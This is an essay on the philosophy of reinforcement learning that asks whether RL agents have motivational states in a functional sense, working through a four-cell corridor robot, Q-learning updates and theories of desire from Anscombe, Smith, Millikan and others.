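# Whether reinforcement learning agents have motivational states in a functional sense

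## How a reinforcement learning system works, and the claim about its motives

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores what just happened, and changes so as to collect higher scores over time. Engineers have used RL to build programs that play chess, Go and Atari games, to teach robots to move, and to adjust the behaviour of language models. People who work with these systems readily say that the chess program wants to win or that the robot is trying to get back to its charger, usually without meaning it literally. The question is whether such a sentence could be literally true, in roughly the way it is true that a cat wants to go out, or whether it is only a convenient way of talking about a machine that has nothing corresponding to a want.

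To decide whether a reinforcement learning system has motives, we need an account of what makes a state a motive, and we need to know which parts of the system might fit it.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

An RL set-up has two parts, the agent and the environment. The agent is the system that learns and chooses. The environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with and cannot change at will. Even parts of the agent's own body may count as environment, as Haas notes in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and produces an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and often partly on chance. The agent also receives a reward, which is a single number that can be positive, negative or zero.

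*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes DQN, a reinforcement learning system that reached human-level play on Atari games in 2015. Its observations are the pixels on the screen, its actions are the joystick and button moves available to a human player, and its reward is the game score.

Calling a reinforcement learning system an "agent" should not be taken as a philosophical claim about it, such as that it has motives. Semler's (2025) doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes a standard textbook that defines an agent as something that acts, and adds that computer scientists expect such a program to do things like adapt to change and pursue goals. According to Semler, computer scientists use the term as a rough label for a type of software. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have proposed a stricter definition, which still includes thermostats if one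 takes into account the process that created them.

A much simpler example than Atari is enough for most purposes. A robot stands in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and at each step it moves one cell left or right. Cell 4 holds a charger, and entering that cell gives a reward of 1. A door is to the left of cell 1, and leaving through it gives a reward of 0.3. Every other move gives no reward. An episode, or one complete run, ends when the robot enters cell 4 or leaves through the door.

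A policy is the rule that determines what the system does given what it observes. "Go right in every cell" is a policy for the corridor, and so is "go left in cell 1, otherwise go right". DQN's policy is too complicated to write down, and a neural network computes it. The network consists of many simple numerical units connected to each other, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights.

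Reinforcement learning (RL) differs in two ways from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers. An image classifier that mislabels a panda is given the correct label, and its mistake doesn't affect which picture comes next. An RL system gets a score for its action but isn't told which action was right, and its actions partly determine what situations it faces next. Butlin stresses that it therefore has to learn how to reach states from which high rewards are available, as well as which action brings the highest immediate reward.

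### Return and value

RL algorithms aim at a total over time, called the return. Most set-ups count later rewards for less than earlier ones, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In the corridor, γ is 0.9. A robot in cell 1 that leaves by the door gets a reward of 0.3 at once. If it goes right to the charger, it gets nothing for entering cells 2 and 3 and then 1 for entering cell 4, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, and going right is the better policy. If γ were 0.5, the return from going right would be only 0.25, and leaving would be better. The rewards are the same in both cases, so one cannot infer the robot's "preferences" from the rewards alone.

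The value of an environment state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the robot always goes right, cell 3 has a value of 1, cell 2 a value of 0.9 and cell 1 a value of 0.81. If it always went left, cell 1 would have a value of 0.3.

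Reward and value are different, and much loose talk about what a system "wants" confuses them. Entering cell 3 gives no reward, yet cell 3 has a high value. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it still has a high expected value because it is a step toward drinking the coffee.

### Stored values, models and fixed weights

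A model-free system keeps estimates of how well actions turn out, or a policy shaped by such experience, and consults no picture of where its actions lead. After training, a model-free robot in cell 1 might hold two numbers, about 0.81 for going right and 0.3 for going left, and it would go right because 0.81 is larger. (How a reward at the end of the corridor comes to raise the estimate for a move at the beginning is the business of the learning rule.)

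A model-based system learns something like a map of what state each action leads to and what reward to expect there, and uses it to work out consequences before it acts. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps these estimates in look-up tables and checks the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead. The number of steps can affect what the system does. From cell 1, a robot that looks two steps ahead finds 0.3 at the door and nothing to the right, so it leaves. If it looks three steps ahead, it finds the charger. Haas reports that scientists who study animal decisions often associate model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed choice. Going by those names, someone looking for goals would look in model-based systems.

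Training and use are often separate phases. Once a system performs well enough, engineers may stop the learning and deploy it with its weights fixed. The corridor robot then goes right whether or not it still receives a reward for arriving, because the reward was needed only for training. If such a robot has motives, they must lie in what training left behind, such as its stored values, policy or model.

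Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that a system has stopped learning. Semler imagines that chess gains a new rule in 2025. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game earlier by playing against itself, would keep breaking the rule however many games it lost, whereas a human player would be expected to adjust her beliefs and desires in response to new information. Semler counts this against describing the program in terms of beliefs and desires. Butlin holds that whether an output is an action depends on the process that produced it, so a system that learned in the right way still acts after it stops learning.

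Freezing looks like a weak reason to deny motives in particular. A person with severe amnesia who can't form lasting memories still wants lunch. Similarly, the frozen robot still responds to which cell it is in, though it can no longer change how it responds.

### The argument for motivational states

No single author appears to have made the full case that RL systems have motives. The version below draws on theories of desire, accounts that describe RL in terms of representations, and work on the simplest forms of agency.

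1. A state is motivational if it has world-to-mind direction of fit (when it and the world disagree, the world is the side that should change, as with a desire and unlike a belief) or if it has a behaviour-guiding role (it helps to select actions, together with information about how things are).
2. RL systems combine representations of their environment with goals about how that environment should be.
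3. Those goals steer what the systems do.
4. So RL systems have motivational states in a functional sense.
5. It does not follow that they have thick agency, which demands more, such as assessing one's reasons and answering for what one does.

Step 2 requires an RL system to represent its environment and to have goals about how things should be. Most of the doubt is about the goals. It is fairly easy to accept that RL systems, at least those with a model, can represent their environment. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) describes RL as control by a policy that maximises expected future reward using a predictive model of the world, and argues that RL offers a way to state action-oriented views of cognition in representational terms. But a predictive model covers only how things are and how they are likely to go, so it doesn't supply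 the goals.

The difficulty is that the reward in a standard RL system is just a number. When the corridor robot enters cell 4, it gets a 1, and it would get the same 1 if cell 4 held a pot plant. It never gets a description of a charged robot, or even of a robot in cell 4, marked as the situation to bring about. The engineer does want the robot charged, and Haas calls the reward in machine learning a means by which researchers communicate what they want the artificial agent to achieve. Yet an engineer can get the intended behaviour without anything in the robot representing what the engineer wanted.

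Some model-free methods show the gap clearly. In Monte Carlo control, which Butlin also describes, the system runs many episodes under one policy, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, averages the totals, and shifts its policy towards the actions with the better averages. A robot trained this way would learn to go right in cell 1 without storing the fact that cell 2 comes next. Butlin still takes the method to be enough for agency, because information about what leads to what shapes the averages. That may well be right, but the method does not give the robot a goal about how the corridor should be.

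The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas. Even if it is true, the hypothesis gives step 2 only limited support. It implies that any given goal can be expressed by some reward signal, but it doesn't establish that the trained system contains a state that sets a condition for the world to meet. Someone might make the similar claim that in RL a goal simply *is* the maximisation of reward. But if the robot's goal were the number itself, the goal would be about reward, and the charger would matter only as a source of it.

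*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) observes that RL designers usually assume a true underlying structure of states, which the system's representations approximate. It contrasts this with living creatures, which typically have no given state structure or reward function because both depend on the goals they are pursuing at the time. For someone crossing a busy road, the position of the crossing is part of the relevant state because she is trying to get across. In the corridor, by contrast, the designer fixed both the cells and the rewards before the robot started moving.

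In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield discuss theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states. Such an animal can compare the two. The corridor robot, as described so far, has no record of a desired state.

One of two ways to defend the argument is to look at model-based systems. In the corridor, R-Max would store an entry for cell 4 with its expected reward and choose its moves by working out how to get there, which is at least closer to having a goal about the environment. A forum post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, takes this idea quite far and likens a model-based RL algorithm to an agent with desires plus a little demon that manipulates those desires.

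The other defence relies on the "or" in step 1. Stored action values help to select what the robot does, given where it is, so they guide behaviour whether or not they describe a desired situation. Step 2 could then be dropped, and the values could replace goals in step 3. The resulting conclusion is weaker, because it would show that the robot's 0.81 is a motive of some sort, but not that it is a motive *to reach the charger*.

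### What "functional" means, and who has asked

A functional definition identifies a mental state by what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour results. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) draws on a widely held account of desire, which goes back to Hume and "characterizes desire by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling". In Semler's example, a teacher wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard. She need not feel anything in particular. Her state counts as a desire because, together with her beliefs, it leads her to look for a marker.

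The definition leaves out feeling, and with it phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it. A functional claim about the corridor robot could therefore be true even if the robot feels nothing. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, either in getting the desired thing or in anticipating it. Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire, since causes are distinct from their effects. This argument works against views based on the pleasure of getting what one wants, but less clearly against views based on anticipation, because someone could still hold that the pleasure of anticipating something is part of wanting it. On such a view, the argument above would show at most that RL systems have states with the same functional role as desires.

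"Functional" here also means more than having a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood and can do it well or badly, but as Butlin points out, it is not an agent, and nobody thinks it wants to pump blood.

Philosophers writing on RL disagree about how far the argument gets. Haas defends a "valuational" theory, on which an organism desires something when it unconsciously assigns subjective reward or expected value to it. This ties desire closely to the quantities RL uses. But the theory is about organisms, and it involves assigning value *to* something, so anyone applying it to machines must still show that the machine represents the thing being valued. Butlin argues that RL systems meet the conditions for minimal agency, the least a system needs in order to act rather than merely produce outputs. In a companion paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds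 that systems which search forward through a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

Semler accepts that a system can have desires without feelings, but denies that existing RL systems have desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the easy way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a rational agent that wants to win. Semler replies that once we know how engineers trained AlphaZero, talk of its beliefs and desires explains nothing further and is at best a coarse shorthand. This objection applies to step 4, and conceding that the systems lack thick agency does not answer it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny more than thick agency. They hold that current AI systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and show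 no true goal-directed behaviour.

RL researchers and philosophers have begun to work on these questions together. On May 1 and 2, 2026, the philosopher Eleonore Neufeld and the computer scientist Philip Thomas held UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* (2026), an invitational meeting whose announcement lists the interpretation of "reward" among the field's underexamined commitments. The programme, UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, includes a talk by Paul de Font-Reaulx on what the reward function corresponds to in natural agents such as humans. He proposes that biological reward signals are evidence about a more basic value, which minds represent and optimise for, much as perception gives evidence about other properties. Butlin spoke about pleasant and unpleasant experience, and Thomas about what should follow if AI systems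 had experiences such as pain. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asked whether an agent with an RL architecture can be genuinely responsible for what it does.

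## What makes a state motivational

In step 1 of the argument for motives in RL systems, a state is motivational if it has world-to-mind direction of fit or a behaviour-guiding role. Both criteria come from philosophers' attempts to define desire. Philosophers often use "desire" broadly, and PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, a guide to the literature, explains the technical use as meaning a motivational mental state. In this sense, a grudging resolve to file one's tax return is as much a desire as a craving for chocolate. Some philosophers question this equation of desire with motivation. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call it the main dogma about desire and contrast it with the view that desires are positive evaluations.

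Computer scientists have borrowed the vocabulary of belief and desire. A belief-desire-intention agent is a program designed with separate stores for the information it treats as true, the goals it is to achieve, and the actions it has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the desires of such a program as its motivational state, and finds only a few approaches that learn desires from data. Swapping the names "beliefs" and "desires" throughout the code would not change how the program runs, so whether a store holds desires must depend on how the program uses it rather than on its label.

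### The shopping list

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, changing the list would not fix the mistake, which Anscombe says "is not in the list but in the man's performance". But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective should correct the record.

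If nobody makes a mistake, a shopping list and a detective's record of what the shopper buys may match word for word. They differ in what has to change when a list and the basket disagree. The shopper has to change the basket to match the list, while the detective has to change the record to match the basket. Later philosophers called this difference "direction of fit" and applied it to states of mind, comparing beliefs to the detective's record and desires to the shopping list.

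An engineer might find a pattern of numbers in a robot that corresponds to "robot in cell 4". The pattern might be a record of where the robot is, a forecast of where it will be or a target for it to reach. The numbers could be identical in all three cases, so the engineer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the pattern is a goal.

"Fit" is still a metaphor, and Michael Smith tried to replace it with something more exact. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) had defended the Humean view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith proposed that the two directions of fit are a difference in what beliefs and desires tend to do when a perception conflicts with their content. For example, if someone's perception represents the road as not dry, a belief that it is dry tends to disappear, while a desire that it be dry tends to endure and disposes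 the person to make it dry. Smith presented this as a rough statement of one part of the difference.

A robot that passes Smith's test is easy to build. The corridor robot needs two registers, one for its estimate of the cell it is in and one for a target cell, and a rule that moves it towards the target whenever the two differ. It starts with an estimate of 1 and a target of 4. When it moves and its sensor registers cell 2, the estimate changes to 2 but the target stays at 4, so the robot keeps moving right. If someone puts it back in cell 1, the estimate drops to 1 and the robot moves right again. By Smith's test, the estimate is the belief and the target is the desire.

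The original corridor robot has no target register. For cell 1, it has two numbers, 0.81 for going right and 0.3 for going left. It is hard even to start the test with these, because Smith's definition needs a condition p, and 0.81 is not obviously about any condition of the corridor.

### What states do and what they ought to do

Smith defines direction of fit causally, by what beliefs and desires tend to do. Anscombe used a normative word, "mistake". On a normative reading, beliefs should change to fit the world, and the world should change to fit our desires. Mark Platts stated this version without endorsing it.

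The two readings can classify a state differently when someone doesn't respond to evidence as they should. A man might go on believing that his brother is alive despite overwhelming evidence that his brother is dead. His state persists as desires are supposed to, so it is hard to class as a belief on the causal reading. On the normative reading, it is a belief that he ought to give up, which seems right. Alex Gregory defends a normative account in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), after discussing a standard objection to Smith's analysis.

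The normative reading also has serious problems, which Sobel and Copp (2001) describe in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Suppose one should believe p only if p is true, but may properly desire p when it is false. Desires can match the world too, when they are satisfied. To explain why failing to match is a fault only in a belief, we must already know that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference we set out to explain. Sobel and Copp also think the account reverses the order of explanation. A state is subject to the standards for beliefs because it is a belief, just as murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing.

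Machines raise the further problem of where the "ought" comes from. If the robot should be in cell 4 only because its engineer wants it there, the motive seems to be the engineer's. The causal reading avoids this problem, and one can test it by changing what the robot senses and observing which register changes. It is therefore the more useful reading here, provided that Sobel and Copp's other objections can be answered.

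### Objections to the causal test

Most of Sobel and Copp's paper concerns the phrase "a perception with the content that not p". On a hot day, a dry road often looks wet in the distance. An experienced driver has a perception with the content that the road is wet, yet has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. So an appearance doesn't reliably end the opposing belief. Smith could say instead that the person comes to *believe* that the road is wet. The old belief would then tend to go, but the definition of belief would be circular. Saying that the person takes the perception as evidence has the same problem, because taking something as evidence also involves believing something about it.

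They also consider allowing any state with the content that not-p. The test then misclassifies states that are neither beliefs nor desires. For example, an intention to visit Paris tends to lapse when one comes to desire not to go, so lapsing is no longer unique to beliefs. The test can also misclassify desires, since a desire to see Paris may lapse once one is content with not having seen it. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) names two problems for the approach. The first is that it is unclear what kind of state should drive out the belief, and Smith's candidate works so much like a belief that the account becomes circular. The second is Sobel and Copp's argument about the descriptive and normative readings.

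Sobel and Copp also offer direct counterexamples. Fred firmly believes that it won't rain, and his belief persists as black clouds roll in, although he admits that it looks like rain. Jim would keep his belief that 2 + 2 = 4 no matter how things appeared to him. Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers, but her desire for them to win lasts only until they start losing.

One reply is that Smith wrote only of tendencies, and a tendency can exist without showing itself, as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. That may answer Fred's case, but it works less well for Jim or the driver, who seem to have no such tendency to mask. Smith suggested looking at betting, since someone who desires p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with p as a prize. But Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a victory awarded as a lottery prize would not satisfy that desire.

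A better reply is to define belief and desire together, as one can define "buyer" and "seller" without circularity by describing a sale. Functionalists often treat mental states this way. They describe the whole pattern of causes that links perception, belief, desire and action, and then look for states that play the roles in it. Sobel and Copp allow for this approach. They deny that direction of fit alone separates beliefs from desires, but they think a plausible functionalism would assign each a variety of roles, including different roles in inference.

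The circularity is even less of a problem for a robot. The robot's version of the puddle is a sensor that briefly reads 4 while the robot is in cell 2. A well-designed robot ignores a single stray reading, so the test has to use the robot's settled estimate of its position, which is already belief-like. But an engineer can check that this estimate follows the robot's real position before deciding whether anything in the robot is a desire. Direction of fit can then serve as one sign of a motivational state among several, though given the objections it can't be more than that.

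### Desire as a part in producing action

The behaviour-guiding half of step 1 is a functionalist idea. Functionalists classify mental states by their role, whatever they are made of, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes the role of desire as working with belief to produce action. According to the encyclopedia's entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that desire is essentially a disposition to act. On that theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and any good feelings or recurring thoughts she may have about tea are side effects. Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* makes the strong claim that every action requires a desire, and that the only other mental state it requires is a belief about means and ends.

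*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a well-known account by Robert Stalnaker, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone desires that p if she is inclined to act in ways that would tend to bring about p if her beliefs were true. She believes that p if she is inclined to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true.

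This definition allows several descriptions of the same behaviour. The original corridor robot goes right in every cell. It might desire the charger and believe that the charger is on the right, or it might desire to be at the right-hand end and have no beliefs about chargers. It might even dread the charger and believe that it is outside the door on the left. Moving the charger to cell 1 may not settle which description is correct. A frozen robot would still go right, which seems to favour the second description, but a robot that desired the charger would do the same if it still believed the charger was on the right. Behaviour in a richer environment would rule out some of these descriptions, but in a four-cell corridor one has to examine the robot's internal workings.

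Having a disposition to act also requires less than having a want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention Warren Quinn's example of a man in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he doesn't enjoy the radio. On Stalnaker's definition, he seems to desire that the radios be on. Chris Heathwood separates wanting in this behavioural sense from being genuinely attracted to something, and argues that only genuine attraction affects how well someone's life goes. A claim about functional motivational states needs only the behavioural sense, so an RL system could meet the definition without finding anything appealing.

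Functionalists disagree about whether machines have beliefs and desires because they disagree about which functional role defines these states. A narrow dispositionalist considers only what a system tends to do and which other states it tends to enter, and leaves conscious feeling aside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that, on this view, a simple RL agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in a way that promoted its goals. A psychofunctionalist takes the role from an empirical theory of human cognition, and may deny that a machine has beliefs or desires because its internal workings differ so much from ours. Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic for this reason.

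Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the contrast to language agents, which are programs built around a large language model with files of observations, goals and plans in plain English. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent began with a written goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plans. A dispositionalist can readily say that this agent desired a party. So can a representationalist, who holds that a desire is an inner representation with the right causal powers, because the sentence in the file has a meaning and helps to cause what the agent does. A psychofunctionalist may still deny that the agent has this desire.

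Whether psychofunctionalism allows machines to have motivational states depends on what psychologists discover about human motivation. If human motivation turned out to depend on learned values, as Haas's valuational theory of desire suggests, the states of a plain RL system might function more like human motivation than those of a language agent whose goals are sentences in a file. Timothy Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward learning, has a similar implication. The dispositional account gives an answer sooner, partly because it sets weaker requirements for having a motivational state.

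### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some states are both belief-like and desire-like, so the two categories discussed so far are not exclusive. She names these states after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Millikan's account rests on what she calls proper function, which is, very roughly, whatever a type of thing has been doing that explains why the type keeps being reproduced. A thing can rarely perform its function and still have it. The eyeblink reflex usually fires when nothing is about to enter the eye, yet its function is to keep foreign matter out. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they make it come true, as a blueprint guides builders. It is descriptive if those mechanisms can perform their own functions in the proper way only when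 some condition holds. For example, a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet will help them stay dry only if there is one there. This approach falls between the causal and the normative readings of direction of fit. A desire to square the circle can never be fulfilled, but it still has the function of bringing about its own fulfilment, whether or not anyone judges that it *ought* to be fulfilled.

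Millikan's simplest example is a hen's food call, which both describes and directs. It describes because it works properly only if there is food where the hen is, and it directs because its function is to bring the chicks over to eat. Millikan assumes that the chicks respond to the call directly, without first forming a belief that there is food over there, calling up a desire to eat, and then drawing a conclusion about what to do.

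This makes a pushmi-pullyu representation simpler than a belief and a desire put together. An animal needs some capacity for practical inference to use a pure description or a pure goal, because it has to combine descriptions with goals before it can act on either. The hen's call requires no such inference. An animal can also have a map without representing facts and goals separately. Evidence suggests that honeybees have a map of their surroundings and mark the position of nectar on it in response to another bee's dance. If a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, Millikan counts the mark as another pushmi-pullyu representation. She suggests that people have such representations too. For example, my intention to be in Leeds on Friday gets me onto the train and also serves as a fact about Friday that I can plan around.

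Learned action values fit this pattern fairly well. The robot's value of 0.81 for going right from cell 1 is accurate if going right from there brings an average return of 0.81. While learning continues, a mismatch changes the number, as it would change a belief. But the robot also goes right because 0.81 is larger than 0.3, without ever combining the fact that the charger is on the right with a goal of reaching it. On this reading, the same number represents the expected return and guides the robot's action, and asking whether it is really a belief or really a desire would be as misguided as asking the same about the hen's call.

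Even as a pushmi-pullyu representation, the action value would direct the robot to perform an action, going right, rather than to bring about a condition of the environment, being at the charger. It would also need a function in Millikan's sense, which depends on how training produced it. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu on teleosemantic theories such as Millikan's, which explain what a representation is about by its function, then all representations must be. That would undermine a main reason for introducing the category, and calling a learned value a pushmi-pullyu would tell us almost nothing about it. Still, the hen's call leads to action differently from a belief combined with a desire, and we can observe that difference without settling what fixes the content of a representation.

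*Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy-of-mind blog, takes a more radical position and rejects the view that desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit. It argues that desires represent how good or bad the options are for the organism, so a desire can be correct or incorrect just as a belief can. If that is right, the fact that the robot's 0.81 is partly like a belief is no reason to deny that it is a desire. But the post also holds that every desire includes some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and the corridor robot has no obvious source of either.

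### The thermostat

The standard objection to functional definitions of this sort is that a thermostat satisfies them. The computer scientist John McCarthy welcomed this result in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a programmer's blog series, recounts his view that a thermostat has three beliefs (that the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). To most people this suggests that the definitions are too broad, because if even a thermostat has a motivational state, finding one in an RL system is not a significant discovery.

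A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 17°C passes Smith's test. When the room cools, the state that corresponds to "OK" disappears, while the setting stays at 20°C and turns the heating on. The thermostat passes more easily than the corridor robot with its stored values, for which we could not identify a proposition p.

One repair is to require that the state represent the condition it brings about. Millikan holds that any theory of representation must explain how *mis*representation is possible, which gives the requirement some content. The requirement excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped, because nothing in the marble represents the bottom. It may not exclude the thermostat. A badly calibrated one might hold the room at 18°C with its dial at 20, which looks like misrepresentation. But the device would work the same way without numerals on its dial,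 so perhaps the 20 represents a temperature only to the people who read it. The requirement could certainly exclude the robot with stored values, the system we were asking about, and it may still admit the thermostat, which was supposed to be the absurd case.

Requiring separate belief-like and desire-like parts excludes simpler devices, such as the cut-out in a kettle, where a metal strip bends at a certain temperature and breaks the circuit. The strip is both the sensor and the setting. The requirement also excludes Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, and with them much animal behaviour. A thermostat with a dial meets the requirement because its thermometer and its setting can be changed independently.

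Requiring that a system be able to switch between different means to the same goal would exclude thermostats. A rat that finds its usual route to food blocked will try another, whereas a thermostat whose boiler has broken keeps signalling for heat. This requirement comes closest to what people have in mind when they deny that thermostats want anything, but it is hard to say how much flexibility is enough. A controller that can also close the blinds has two means of warming a room, but it would be odd if adding the blinds gave it wants. The requirement also has to concern how a system would select means rather than how it moves, since a paralysed person may badly want a drink of water and have no means of getting one. The system would then need something like a model of what leads to what.

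Requiring learning also excludes the ordinary thermostat, and Fred Dretske gave learning a central place in explaining how what a state represents can affect behaviour. But learning seems neither necessary nor sufficient for motivation. A newborn baby presumably wants milk without having learned to, and a heating controller that learns when its owners get home is no closer to wanting anything than an ordinary thermostat is.

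Block's contrast between behaviourism and functionalism in *Troubles with Functionalism* suggests another answer. A behaviourist holds that a system desires something just in case it gives the right outputs for the right inputs. A functionalist denies that this is sufficient, because a system could do so and still lack the inner states that a desire requires. The more of those states one includes in the role of desire, such as rival desires and inferences about means, the less a thermostat seems to have desires. Dennett, who ascribes beliefs and desires when doing so predicts behaviour successfully, gets a similar result by requiring that the ascription explain more than treating the system as an artefact would.

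None of the repairs both excludes thermostats and includes everything that plainly wants something. It therefore seems better to accept that a thermostat has a motivational state in a very minimal sense, and to ask how much more other systems have. This makes the conclusion about RL systems less exciting but not trivial, because the marble and the kettle's cut-out have no such state, and the robot with stored values may not either.

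### Five marks of a motivational state

Because of the "or" in step 1, a state qualifies if it meets either half of the definition, which obscures the difference between a learned value and a target. The list below separates the features so that one can check each individually. It is a working summary and not anyone's theory. A thermostat with a dial probably has all five features, and none is strictly necessary. Sue's short-lived loyalty to the 49ers, for example, lacks the last one.

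1. The state is about a condition of the environment, such as the robot's being in cell 4, and there is a fact about whether that condition holds.
2. When the condition does not hold, the system acts to change the environment and does not revise the state.
3. The state works together with a separate representation of how things are, so that the same target sends the robot right from cell 1 and left from a cell beyond it.
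4. Changing the state alone redirects behaviour. If an experimenter overwrites the target "cell 4" with "cell 2" and alters nothing else, the robot heads for cell 2.
5. The state lasts until the condition is met or something else displaces it. A robot that someone carries back to the start sets off again.

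## The reward signal and the values learned from it

Someone who knew the corridor's layout could calculate the values given so far, such as 0.81 for going right from cell 1. A robot new to the corridor has to learn them by moving around in it, starting with guesses and correcting them towards the true values. This bears on whether the robot has motives, because a number that is corrected towards the truth looks more like a belief than a want.

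### The update rule

Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, is one of the simplest ways to learn action values. After each move, the robot changes its estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the cell the robot was in, a is the move it made, r is the reward it got, and s′ is the cell it ended up in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value the robot stores for any move from the new cell, or 0 if the episode has ended. So r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return, which combines the reward just received with the robot's stored estimate of what follows. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error the robot corrects in each update.

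Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 as before, and every value starts at 0. The robot walks from cell 1 to the charger three times and updates after each step. On the first walk, the moves out of cells 1 and 2 earn nothing and lead to cells whose values are still 0, so the values of those moves stay at 0. The move out of cell 3 earns 1, and its value rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the robot steps from cell 2 into cell 3, where the best move now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value of going right from cell 2 becomes 0.225. The value of going right from cell 1 changes only on the third walk, when it rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.10.

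| Value of going right from | After walk 1 | After walk 2 | After walk 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| cell 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

At this stage, if the robot has also left by the door three times, it values going left from cell 1 at about 0.26 and going right at 0.10. A robot that always took the higher-valued action would keep leaving and never learn that the charger is worth more. Engineers therefore make the robot take some of its moves at random, which they call exploration. After two more walks to the charger, the robot would value going right from cell 1 at about 0.41, more than it could ever value going left.

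Computer scientists call this way of correcting an earlier guess with a later one temporal-difference learning. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, explains it with a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If she gives a 90% chance on Monday and a 60% chance on Tuesday, she can conclude that Monday's figure was too high without waiting for Saturday. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals closely follows the prediction error. This is a large part of why philosophers of mind are interested in the algorithm.

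### Whether reward is what the system wants

Abel and colleagues quote the field's standard textbook, which describes an RL agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Taken literally, this means that the agent wants only reward.

The update rule gives us some reason to doubt this. When the robot chooses a move in cell 1, it looks up two stored values and takes the larger. It uses the reward r only afterwards, to correct the value of the move it has made. Butlin, in his talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, makes the same point about neural networks in model-free training. The reward changes the weights after the network has turned its input into an output, so the reward makes no difference to how the network processed that input. Similarly, if a woman's tastes changed slightly every night according to a number in a file that she never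 saw, they might drift towards whatever made the number high, but she would have no desire for the number to be high.

Butlin also gives an exception. In algorithm distillation, a method developed by Laskin and colleagues, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) receives a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards as input. It can connect a reward with what came before it and use that to choose its next action. Using rewards as information is still not the same as wanting them. A student may study her exam marks to find out which way of revising works best for her without caring about the marks for their own sake.

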